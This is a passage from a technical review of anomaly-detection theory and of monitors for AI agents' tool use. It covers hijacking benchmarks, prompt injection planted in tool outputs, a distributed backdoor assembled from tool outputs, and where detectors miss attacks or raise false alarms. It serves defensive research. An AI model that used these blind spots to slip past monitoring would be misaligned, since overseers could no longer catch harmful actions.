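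When ordinary behavior and outliers overlap, a perfect model of ordinary behavior can detect outliers less well than a wrong one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary values follow a bell curve around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score based on the true density of ordinary values flags very low values as well as very high ones, and its AUROC is 0.855. Treating higher values as more suspicious describes ordinary values poorly, but it gives an AUROC of 0.921 because the outliers tend to be higher.

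Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with image models. They treated a trained image generator as the true source of ordinary images, then trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples for a deliberately short time. The generator separated its own images from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.96, while the rough copy reached 0.98.

Overlap creates another problem, which Fang, Li and colleagues analyze in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of their 2022 conference paper. They call detection "learnable" if one training procedure, given only ordinary examples, gets ever closer to the lowest error its classifiers can achieve, for every pair of ordinary and outlier distributions under consideration. They prove that if every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable, except with trivial sets of classifiers.

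The proof uses the fact that the best policy depends on how common outliers are. Suppose 1% of ordinary sessions and all disasters have 10 calls and 1 write. If disasters make up more than about 1% of all sessions, flagging every session with these counts leads to the fewest mistakes. Otherwise, it is better to flag none of them. The reference set contains no disasters, so even an infinite one can't show which policy is better.

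Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable even when outliers overlap with normal data, if the share of outliers is known. "Learnable" here means only that the detector approaches the lowest possible error, which may still be high.

### The same session can be typical or strange

A low probability density seems like a natural definition of an outlier, but density depends on the scale of measurement. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of scale, then

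p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Where f stretches the scale, it spreads points out and lowers their density. Where it compresses the scale, it raises their density.

Suppose an agent sends m megabytes per session, and z, the base-10 logarithm of m, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope of z with respect to m is 1/(2.303m), so the probability density per megabyte is the density per unit of z divided by 2.303m.

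| Data sent | z | Density in z | Density per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | −2 | 0.054 | 2.3 |
| 1 megabyte | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 100 megabytes | 2 | 0.054 | 0.00023 |

On the logarithmic scale, the 10-kilobyte session is an outlier. A detector that flags the 5% of sessions with the lowest density would flag it, because the cutoff is at 1.96 standard deviations. On the megabyte scale, the density peaks near 5 kilobytes, so the same session is close to the most typical one possible. Nothing about the agent or the probabilities has changed. (Switching from megabytes to kilobytes would not have this effect, because it stretches the whole scale equally.)

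In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove that such reversals are always possible for continuous data if the density is above zero everywhere in a region without gaps or dents. For example, replacing each amount of data by its percentile makes the density the same everywhere, so no session is an outlier. Engineers could also change the original density p(x) at each point to almost any density s(x) by stretching the scale there by p(x)/s(x), because stretching divides the density by that factor.

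Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that when data has two or more features, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. They first transform the data to spread it evenly over a square. They then rotate a disk containing both points, with a half turn in the inner part that decreases to no turn at the edge. This swaps the points but keeps the data evenly spread, so reversing the first step restores the original distribution. An embedding whose values form a bell curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the points far from its center are the ones people care about.

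Engineers routinely take logarithms and percentiles, which can change what a detector flags even though, as Le Lan and Dinh concede, people rarely choose features to fool it. The choice of features can matter just as much. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) gives an example with a density model of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the model used raw pixels, handwritten digits looked normal and many of the photographs looked like outliers. When it used features from a neural network, the photographs looked normal and the digits didn't. Those features discard information, so this is not strictly a case of the theorem, but it also shows that what counts as an outlier can depend on how the data is represented.

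Tool names are discrete, and renaming a tool consistently doesn't change how probable its use is, but the way tools are grouped does affect novelty scores. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of pictures of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and each animal's breeds are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that tracks breeds would therefore score every dog as more novel than any cat. An agent with 100 separate tools for reading database tables and one tool for sending mail could produce the same distortion.

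The ratio q(x)/p(x) avoids the problem of scale, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But it requires a guess about q, the distribution of outliers. Anyone who uses a density score implicitly assumes that outliers are evenly spread, but what counts as even depends on the scale, so choosing a representation means making an assumption about which differences matter. For example, if outliers range from 1 kilobyte to 100 megabytes and are spread evenly per megabyte, about one in 11,000 is below 10 kilobytes. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one in five is.

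### Image models that gave unfamiliar pictures higher likelihoods

Researchers saw these problems in practice before most of the theory existed. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested several types of generative model, including normalizing flows, on images from outside their training data. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images of dogs, trucks and horses. The same happened with other pairs of datasets, such as clothing and handwritten digits. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributed the problem in flows partly to the models learning how neighboring pixels relate, which is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

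One proposed remedy was to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains why a likelihood could be too high. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, 100 heads in a row is the most likely sequence of 100 tosses, but nearly all real sequences contain about 75 heads. The method worked on many of the difficult image pairs, though results for the same pair varied drastically between models.

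Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the models were wrong. A distribution of animal and vehicle images should never produce an image of a house number, so the true likelihood of one is zero. If outliers have zero density, it stays zero under any change of coordinates, and a perfect model would detect them all.

Very small errors can make a model rate outliers as more likely than ordinary images. Suppose there are a million equally likely ordinary images and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the outliers gives each of them a slightly higher likelihood than any ordinary image. The average log-likelihood of ordinary images drops only from −13.816 to −13.826, which a test of the model's general quality could easily miss.

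They also showed that a standard image model can represent the difference between clothing and digits. Trained normally on clothing, it detected digits with an AUROC of 0.097, far worse than guessing. When they also trained it to give digits low likelihoods, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing barely changed (from −1,550 to −1,562). But this added training required examples of the outliers in advance.

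Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the true likelihood of a house number is zero, because even slight random noise in the pixels would make every image possible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly test the assumption that it is zero. The assumption looks weaker for agents than for photographs, since a dangerous session may consist entirely of ordinary actions.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

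Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that standard fully connected neural networks can learn to detect all non-overlapping outliers only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector would then eventually see every ordinary session and could flag everything else. This might be feasible for the 2,121 combinations of calls and writes in the earlier example, but ten calls to an agent's 20 tools can form about ten trillion sequences, before counting their arguments.

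Garov and Chaudhuri assumed only that the outlier and reference distributions do not overlap. Detection was impossible under this assumption, even when they allowed any classifier and set no advance limit on the number of examples, because infinitely many outlier distributions are consistent with any finite reference set. They then tested further assumptions.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
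|---|---|
| Every outlier is more than a known distance from all ordinary sessions | Yes |
| The density of ordinary sessions, or of outliers, changes at a limited rate | Yes |
| Everything between two ordinary sessions is also ordinary | Not with two or more features |
| The same, and ordinary sessions have a continuous density | Yes |

The detector for the assumption about distance accepts a session that lies within the known distance of any reference session and flags the rest, which amounts to a nearest-neighbor score with k = 1. If the assumption holds, the detector never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows. Engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need, provided that ordinary behavior stays within a region of known size, but with many features that number could be enormous.

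These assumptions are not equally plausible for agents. An agent with two very different jobs may never do anything in between, so behavior that falls between two ordinary sessions may not be ordinary. If the features record only calls and writes, the assumption about distance fails for the session that deletes the only backup. It could hold if a feature also recorded whether a file was the last copy.

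### Near and far outliers

Image researchers distinguish "far" outliers, which differ from ordinary images in both content and style, from "near" outliers, which resemble them. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits are far and photographs of other kinds of object are near. OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks, scores the two groups separately. Fang and colleagues define far outliers as those beyond a fixed distance, and show that nearest-neighbor detection can succeed on them under suitable conditions. They consider it an open theoretical question when near outliers, which may overlap with ordinary images, can be detected.

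Tests by Li and colleagues show this gap. They used networks trained to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary photographs caused false alarms. The near outliers were photographs of objects outside those categories, and the far ones were pictures of textures. For each network, the table shows the lowest miss rate among four scores based on the network's confidence.

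| Network | Near outliers missed | Far outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 52% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 66% | 44% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 45% | 33% |

ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large network pretrained on internet-scale data, was the best of the four on both groups but still missed nearly half of the near outliers. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because picking the best of the four scores requires some outliers to test them on. Pretraining can also make outliers less new. Li and colleagues saw detection improve sharply in networks whose pretraining data included the larger collection that the near outliers came from.

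To estimate how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's features, using labeled examples of both ordinary images and near outliers. Even with these labels, its AUROC on ViT-G/14 DINOv2 features stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But no score can recover information that the features lack, including newer distance scores such as Mahalanobis++ (2025) and MahaVar (2026).

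### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on distance or confidence scores measure the wrong thing, so better formulas won't fix them. Distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

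A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart reached 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task didn't require learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the network's features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Larger networks have more useful features, but also many irrelevant ones that add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best combinations for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

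Confidence scores can flag ordinary inputs as novel and miss inputs that are novel. A classifier may be unsure which object to name in an ordinary photograph that shows several. Such photographs were hard to separate from near outliers, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of stripes as about ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false-alarm rate, confidence scores failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, based on image captions. This evidence is limited because both collections use the same three answers, so the model may have answered many of the new pairs correctly, and there was no harm in letting those through.

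The usual remedies have limits too. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Training on example outliers, known as outlier exposure, improved detection on most of the image collections they tested, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Better density models didn't reliably help. As they deliberately made one fit ordinary images less well, it became steadily better at detecting near outliers.

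They conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

p(outlier | x) = s·q(x) / [s·q(x) + (1 − s)·p(x)]

where s is the share of outliers. A reference set helps engineers estimate p, but it contains no information about q or s. So the right question also has no answer without assumptions about outliers, and the theorem by Zhang and colleagues applies to this score like any other.

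The best reply to the critique is to state those assumptions and check whether they are reasonable. Garov and Chaudhuri had already suggested that existing detectors may work on benchmarks because real data satisfy some of the conditions that make detection learnable. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work if its training examples represent the outliers that will appear later. Their criticism applies most strongly to detectors whose assumptions nobody chose, such as one that measures distance using features learned for telling cats from trucks.

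For a narrow agent, a useful assumption can be simple. Suppose a scheduling agent only reads calendars and sends invitations to employees. Engineers might assume that any outlier worth catching will involve a tool or recipient absent from the reference set. A list of known tools and recipients would then catch every such case, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever somebody new joined the company. The assumption fails if the agent pastes a confidential salary list into an invitation to a regular recipient. An engineer could spot that gap by reading the assumption, and could add a check on the invitations' contents.

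## Detectors that read tool calls, text and workflow graphs

A list of known tools and recipients can work for a scheduling agent because someone can write down everything it is supposed to use or contact. Detectors for more general agents usually learn from recorded sessions instead. Their input can range from a few tool counts to the full text, and it affects which differences between sessions they can detect and how well they handle new tools.

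### What each representation keeps

The simplest way to represent an agent's behavior is to count its calls to each tool. If an agent looks up customer records, saves them to a file and emails the file to a stranger, the counts are one lookup, one save and one email. They leave out the order of the calls and the recipient of the email, so emailing the file to a colleague would produce the same counts. Tools missing from the training data aren't counted, so the detector ignores them.

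Behavioral features describe a session without naming its tools. Abbasi and colleagues used ten of them, including the number of calls, the number of different tools and the average length of the tools' outputs. Such features still apply after a company replaces all its tools, but they can't distinguish looking up customer records from looking up the weather. Two of the ten estimate how many calls change something by searching tool names for words such as "send" or "delete". Judged against an AI assistant's labels, this search found only 44% of what it should have.

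A sequence model reads the tool names in order. It could learn that sending an email after a lookup is riskier than sending one before, but the names still don't show who received the email.

Embeddings of the arguments and outputs carry some of that information. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much they help on RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which attackers alter the arguments of tool calls, the tools' outputs or both. A neural network that read tool names, output lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments had an AUROC of 0.640. With embeddings instead, the same kind of network reached 0.917. (All the attacks targeted one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the network may partly have recognized that model's style.)

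Detectors that rely on embeddings can still miss small changes. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding, even if the new file contains payroll data. In one of Zavrak's runs, the detector caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and outputs, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered arguments alone.

The full text of a session preserves every recorded detail, including the stranger's address. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read whole sessions and identify the first faulty step. They made nearly 32,000 faulty sessions by inserting errors into good ones and having another language model write the rest. The faults were failed tasks, wasted steps and carrying on when the agent should have stopped, which means few of them were dangerous.

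TrajAD scored 83.1 out of 100 for detecting faults in simulated physical environments when its training left out all such tasks, almost the same as the 83.8 it reached when training included them. Its success rate at finding the exact step where the fault occurred fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This is good evidence that a text detector can transfer to new tasks, but the kinds of fault were the same in training and testing. TrajAD may also have learned to recognize the writing of the model that completed the faulty sessions.

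Graphs add links between steps. Zavrak linked two calls if they were consecutive or if text from one tool's output appeared in the arguments of a later call. In the example, such a link could show that the customer records ended up in the email. But on RAS-Eval, the links added little to the embeddings. Three types of graph network scored between 0.891 and 0.917, and a network without links scored 0.896. A set of decision trees that used only the average and maximum of each session's embeddings scored highest, at 0.975.

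### Learning from harmless sessions alone

The detectors described so far all learned from labeled attacks or faults. In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a graph detector on 4,494 harmless sessions and no real attacks. The sessions came from text-based household, science and shopping tasks. In each graph, the nodes record which agent acted, what type of action it took, which tool it used and whether the step succeeded. The links record the order of steps, delegation between agents, messages and the flow of data.

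For training, Skynet makes two kinds of altered copies of each graph. Some have only harmless changes, such as two independent steps in swapped order. The others break one rule of orderly work with as small a change as possible: an agent acts outside its role, a step takes data from an unusual source, a hand-off is missing or a series of retries runs too long. Two neural networks, one for the content of the steps and one for the structure of the graph, learn to place each session near its harmless copies and far from its broken copies and other sessions. This is a form of outlier exposure, so what Skynet detects depends partly on what its builders thought could go wrong.

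After training, Skynet divides the harmless sessions into 150 clusters. Its novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest cluster center:

S(G) = min ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

Here z(G) is the combined output of the two networks for session G, and cₖ is the center of cluster k. Having many centers matters because ordinary work takes many forms. In a separate run, replacing them with a single center reduced the share of harmful or failed sessions that Skynet caught from 94.8% to 65.6%.

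| Test collection | Harmful or failed sessions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behavior) | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench (failures without an attacker) | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench (attacks and agent failures) | 497 | 82.7% |

Skynet flagged 5 of 562 harmless test sessions (0.9%). On ATBench, it caught all 25 sessions with malicious tool execution, but only 74% of the 77 in which a tool's output or other outside content contained planted instructions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues explain that the sessions it missed looked the most like harmless ones.

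A serious weakness of these results is that all the harmless sessions came from one collection, ETO, while all the harmful ones came from the three collections in the table. Different research groups released these collections and may have used different agents or recorded sessions differently, so Skynet could have done well partly by detecting which sessions were not from ETO. Two of AgentErrorBench's three task environments also appear in ETO, so unfamiliar tasks can't fully explain the results on it. But Skynet caught every example of all 17 types of failure in AgentErrorBench, from wasteful plans to hallucinations. This is consistent with a difference in how the sessions were produced, but doesn't prove one.

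ATBench also contains 503 safe sessions, which Skynet's test left out. When Zavrak trained several detectors on labeled safe and unsafe ATBench sessions, their AUROCs were only between 0.73 and 0.78. A detector trained without labels probably wouldn't do much better. Running Skynet on the 503 safe sessions would be an easy way to find out how much its success depends on the source of the data.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tested a detector on good and bad plans from the same sources. It learned from 5,752 good plans, each a list of steps for a stated task. One part of the network learns to match tasks with plans, and another is an autoencoder that rebuilds each plan. Training minimizes

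max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error

where d is a distance between the network's codes for a task and a plan. The first term is zero once a task is closer to its own plan than to another task's plan by at least 1. The "wrong" plans in training are therefore good plans for other tasks.

GPT-5 created the bad plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. Advani used some of them to set the alarm threshold and others for testing, but none for training the network. In a test on 1,000 good and 836 bad plans, the detector caught 91% of the bad ones with a precision of 94%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 5%. However, many of the inserted steps were plainly out of place, such as closing the music app halfway through a search for new songs. A harmful step that suited the task would probably be harder to detect.

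Standard outlier detectors did much worse on the same plans. Advani gave them the average embedding of each plan's steps and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of bad plans caught. Isolation forest scored 0.53. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary examples, scored 0.55, and an autoencoder scored 0.69. Flagging every plan would have scored 0.63. Averaging is a likely cause of the low scores, because one strange step among ten contributes only a tenth of the average.

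Trajectory Guard also caught 86% of the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set included harmless sessions, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100% of both.

### The same data with and without labels

Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied an attack in which several tools each add one piece of an encrypted program to their normal output. After the agents finish, a separate component collects the pieces and runs the program. The researchers recorded 2,082 sessions in two environments, one with database tools and one with weather, news and map services. The attack succeeded in 428 of them.

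They fitted three outlier detectors (isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor) to clean sessions only. They also trained two detectors on labeled data: a set of decision trees that used statistics of the text, such as how random it looks, and a language model that read the text itself. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Detector | Both environments mixed | Trained in one environment, tested in the other |
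|---|---|---|
| Three outlier detectors, no attacks in training | Below 0.7 | At or below about 0.5 |
| Decision trees, labeled attacks | 0.988 | 0.864 and 0.896 |
| Language model, labeled attacks | 0.990 | 0.886 and 0.951 |

The labels gave the supervised detectors another advantage. A session counted as unsafe only if the hidden program ran, so the "safe" sessions included 553 that contained pieces of it. A detector that spotted the pieces perfectly, but couldn't tell whether the program would run, would have an AUROC of about 0.83, and the outlier detectors scored well below that.

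Generic novelty scores failed to pick out encrypted text, even though it is conspicuous among weather reports. Fernandez Arias and colleagues suggest two reasons. Averaging statistics over a whole session dilutes the one or two steps that look odd, and a detector that has never encountered an attack can't distinguish the oddities that matter. The first reason is easy to believe, because a supervised detector that read one step at a time caught at least 93.7% of the successful attacks, with false alarms on about 1% of the sessions that contained no pieces.

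Training on harmless sessions first and adding labels later did not help either. Zavrak trained a graph network on harmless sessions from RAS-Eval, then continued training it on labeled ones. With a tenth of the labels, its AUROC was 0.686, compared with 0.800 for a network trained only on the labeled sessions. With all the labels, the two networks had practically equal AUROCs.

*TRACE* (Johns, 2026) is a computer security detector, and its data come from ordinary computers and connected devices rather than AI agents. It represents system activity as graphs of programs, files, devices and their interactions, and captures each graph's overall shape, such as how separate parts join together. It learns from harmless graphs and scores a new one by its average distance to the five most similar graphs in the training data.

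Johns reports that TRACE beat a supervised graph network on one of three datasets, with an F1 of 0.583 against 0.367. But half of TRACE's test graphs were attacks, so flagging every graph would have given an F1 of 0.67. The false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and the share of attacks caught.

| Dataset | Attacks TRACE caught | Harmless graphs TRACE flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 99.6% | About 16% |
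| GraSec-IoT | 90.9% | About 43% |
| Unicorn Wget | 71.0% | About 68% |

TRACE came out ahead on Unicorn Wget, but it did barely better than guessing there. On StreamSpot, the supervised network caught 93.3% of attacks, somewhat fewer than TRACE, but raised no false alarms. The two methods' F1 scores aren't strictly comparable because their test sets contained different shares of attacks. TRACE also used labeled attacks to set its threshold, and Johns acknowledges that it could give a low score to an attack with ordinary features and an ordinary shape.

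### A good ranking can still mean mostly false alarms

Supervised detectors look better in most of these comparisons, but the test conditions favored them. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven such evaluations and found problems besides the unrealistic share of attacks. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold, such as AUROC, and six included no test on a second benchmark or data source.

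They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web use, coding and medicine. Every detector they trained learned from labeled hijacked sessions, and the dangerous test sessions were also hijacked. The study therefore measures how the detectors perform when tools and data sources change, not how they would handle a wholly new kind of harm.

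They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. The last column gives the precision if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% |
| Tool counts and behavioral features | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Call sequence and behavioral features | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
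| Word counts from the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 77% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.936, three out of four alarms from the sequence model would be false. If only one session in a thousand were hijacked, the tool-count detector's precision would fall from 7.6% to 0.4%.

The mix of harmless sessions matters about as much. That detector's precision of 7.6% assumes that 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, which resemble attacks. Precision would be 11.7% if none were hard negatives and 3.9% if all were. A company whose agents often send money or delete files for good reasons may see precision closer to 3.9%.

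### When the tools are unfamiliar

Abbasi and colleagues measure how familiar a test's tools are with what they call tool coverage:

κ = calls to tools that appear in the harmless training sessions / all tool calls in the test

If agents in a test make 1,000 calls and 600 are to tools from the training data, coverage is 60%. Because coverage is based on calls, one new tool that agents use constantly lowers it more than ten new tools they rarely use.

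The researchers lowered coverage without changing anything else by hiding a growing share of the tool names from the detectors. At coverages of 78%, 48% and 23%, the detector with tool counts had AUROCs of 0.853, 0.825 and 0.800. The detector with only behavioral features stayed at 0.830 throughout, so the two performed about equally when roughly half the calls were to unfamiliar tools, and the behavioral detector did better at lower coverage. The sequence model fell from best of the three to worst as coverage dropped.

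| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tool counts and behavioral features | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Call sequence and behavioral features | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The sequence model has the best results on familiar tools, but it is the wrong choice for a workplace where most tools are new.

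Tool coverage may also explain why two studies got different results on new tasks. Zavrak found that a detector using tool names and other metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.640 when they didn't. Abbasi and colleagues found almost no loss on new tasks. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in a domain use the same tools, so coverage stayed at 100%. Zavrak's tasks used different sets of tools, which let the detector learn which tools went with which task. Results on unseen tasks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tools the tasks used.

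In a harder test, the researchers left one of the five domains out of training, along with all its tools. The sequence model's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.74, while detectors that read text scored 0.90 or above in every domain. This is partly because an embedding of a new tool's name and output still carries some meaning. But the same language model wrote the sessions in all five domains, so these detectors had already been trained on text with its habits.

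### Why unseen tools break a detector

The detector that uses tool counts is a logistic regression. It rescales each count by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation, then multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose training sessions called the mail tool twice on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A session without mail calls then gets −2 for that feature, and if the weight is −0.5, this adds 1 to the score.

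A session that uses only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool, so it receives all of these contributions. In the tests with a missing domain, the contributions added 1.65 to 1.90 to every session's score. The score is the logarithm of the odds that a session is hijacked, so this multiplied the odds by five to seven. Only 11% to 15% of training sessions had received such a large contribution from their tool counts. The scores of both harmless and hijacked sessions moved towards the alarm threshold, and many harmless sessions crossed it.

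The AUROC drops because the model learned its weights for the behavioral features together with those for the tool counts. If a count carries the same information as session length, for example, the model can give length little weight. Once the counts stop varying, they add the same amount to every score and no longer affect the ranking, and the remaining weights rank sessions worse than weights learned for the behavioral features alone.

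The sequence model fails in a similar way. It learns a short list of numbers for each known tool and uses one shared list for all unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned useful values for the shared list. The list's effect on the score was essentially arbitrary, and it happened to be large. In the missing domains, the tool part of the model raised the scores of harmless sessions by an average of 6.5 compared with harmless training sessions, enough to multiply the model's estimated odds of a hijacking by more than 600.

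The remedy is dropout, which hides some tool names during training. For the logistic regression, Abbasi and colleagues added a second copy of the training data without any tool counts. For the sequence model, they replaced each tool name with an "unknown" marker 20% of the time. The sessions kept their labels, so the models learned to classify sessions with unknown tools from the other features.

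With all names hidden, dropout raised the sequence model's AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 and kept its false-alarm rate at 5% to 7%. It didn't reduce performance on familiar tools, where the AUROC was 0.943. But 0.794 is still lower than the 0.830 of the plain behavioral features. Dropout stops an unknown tool from distorting the score, but it gives the detector no information about what the tool does, such as whether it reads a calendar or transfers money.

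### Thresholds fail for other reasons too

The detector that used embeddings of each step had no untrained input, because its text encoder could process any tool name. Its threshold still failed in new domains. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in medicine, coding and web use, and it caught only 35% of attacks in banking and 62% in email.

Similar failures occurred in the study of hidden programs. The decision trees trained on the weather, news and map tools ranked sessions with database tools fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but caught none of the successful attacks. Attacked sessions scored higher than most others but still fell below the threshold, which had been set using the weather, news and map tools.

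Engineers can reset a detector's threshold without labels. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabeled sessions from each missing domain and moved the threshold until the share of alarms matched the original test. This lowered the false-alarm rate of the detector with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%. For the sequence model, a similar adjustment at a 2% attack rate would have caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. A new threshold can limit the number of alarms, but it doesn't fix a detector's poor ranking of sessions.

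### Moving to another benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, which contains recordings of five commercial models doing simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The test included 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo user tasks.

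| What the detector reads | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool counts and behavioral features | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Call sequence and behavioral features | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts from the full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors transferred from AgentDrift to AgentDojo did better than guessing. The right-hand column shows that most of the representations contained useful information about AgentDojo, so the problem was what the detectors had learned on AgentDrift. The evidence for this is weaker for behavioral features, which were only moderately useful even when the detector was trained on AgentDojo itself.

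The full-text detector had learned patterns in each benchmark's wording. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign sessions but only 5% of hijacked ones, apparently because each category of session followed its own template. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and no harmless ones. Searching for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. The search would also flag 95% of the sessions in which the agent ignored the planted instructions, so it detects attempted attacks rather than hijacked agents.

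The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a hijacked session, so the researchers can't tell which difference caused the failure. They also tested transfer in only one direction. The reversal between tool counts and behavioral features may be partly specific to AgentDrift, whose domains share no tools. It did not appear consistently when the researchers left out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time.

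AlignmentCheck, the judge that looks for actions serving a goal the user did not set, was trained on neither benchmark. It reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs, so the planted instructions never reach it. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures may be slightly too high, because Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated the judge's prompt on AgentDojo.

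Even so, most of the judge's alarms would be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones, so its precision would be 9.6%, or about nine false alarms for each real one. With Claude, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions, which would give a precision of 32%, but the test had 392 harmless sessions, so the true precision could plausibly be between 20% and 59%. On AgentDrift, the judge with Claude flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and its precision would be 5.4%.

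The judge also depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names on AgentDrift, the judge's AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A language model can infer a good deal about what a call does from a new tool's name if it is something like "transfer_funds", even if no training session contained that tool, but if the name is something like "tool_17", the model has only the arguments to use.

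## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

An agent that calls a tool named "tool_17" has usually read a description of what the tool does, so its model's activations may carry information that the tool's name doesn't. A detector could read those activations instead of the session's record. This detector couldn't distinguish two sessions with identical text, because the model would compute the same activations for both. But a small difference in the text, such as one remark in an old email, can lead a model to the same action through a different internal computation, and this difference may be easier to find in the activations than in the text.

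### Asking for the reason behind an output

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, turned this into a research program called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a model that predicts what cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. In a trusted set of cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear, but a thief is going to swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted images look the same, but to get them right the model has to account for the fake, which it never had to do in the trusted cases.

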